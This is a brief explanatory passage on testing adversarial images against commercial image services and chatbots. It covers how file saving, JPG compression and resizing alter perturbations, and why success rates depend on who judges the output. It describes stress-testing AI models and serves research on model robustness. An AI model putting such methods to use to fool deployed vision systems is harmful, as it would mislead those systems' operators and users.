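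A service also receives an image file, whereas many experiments pass unrounded numbers directly to the victim model. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG before testing them. Rounding to whole numbers moves each value by at most 0.5, which is small compared with a limit of 16. JPG compression can do more damage because it discards fine detail. The service may then resize or crop the image.

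Success is also harder to define on commercial systems. An image service may return several labels at once, and a chatbot returns a description. If the label for a photograph of a terrier changes from "terrier" to "dog", the change would count as an error in an ImageNet test, but a user would probably not consider it one. A chatbot might mention the dog but get its surroundings wrong. Success rates on a commercial system therefore depend on who or what judges the answers, as well as on the date and model version.
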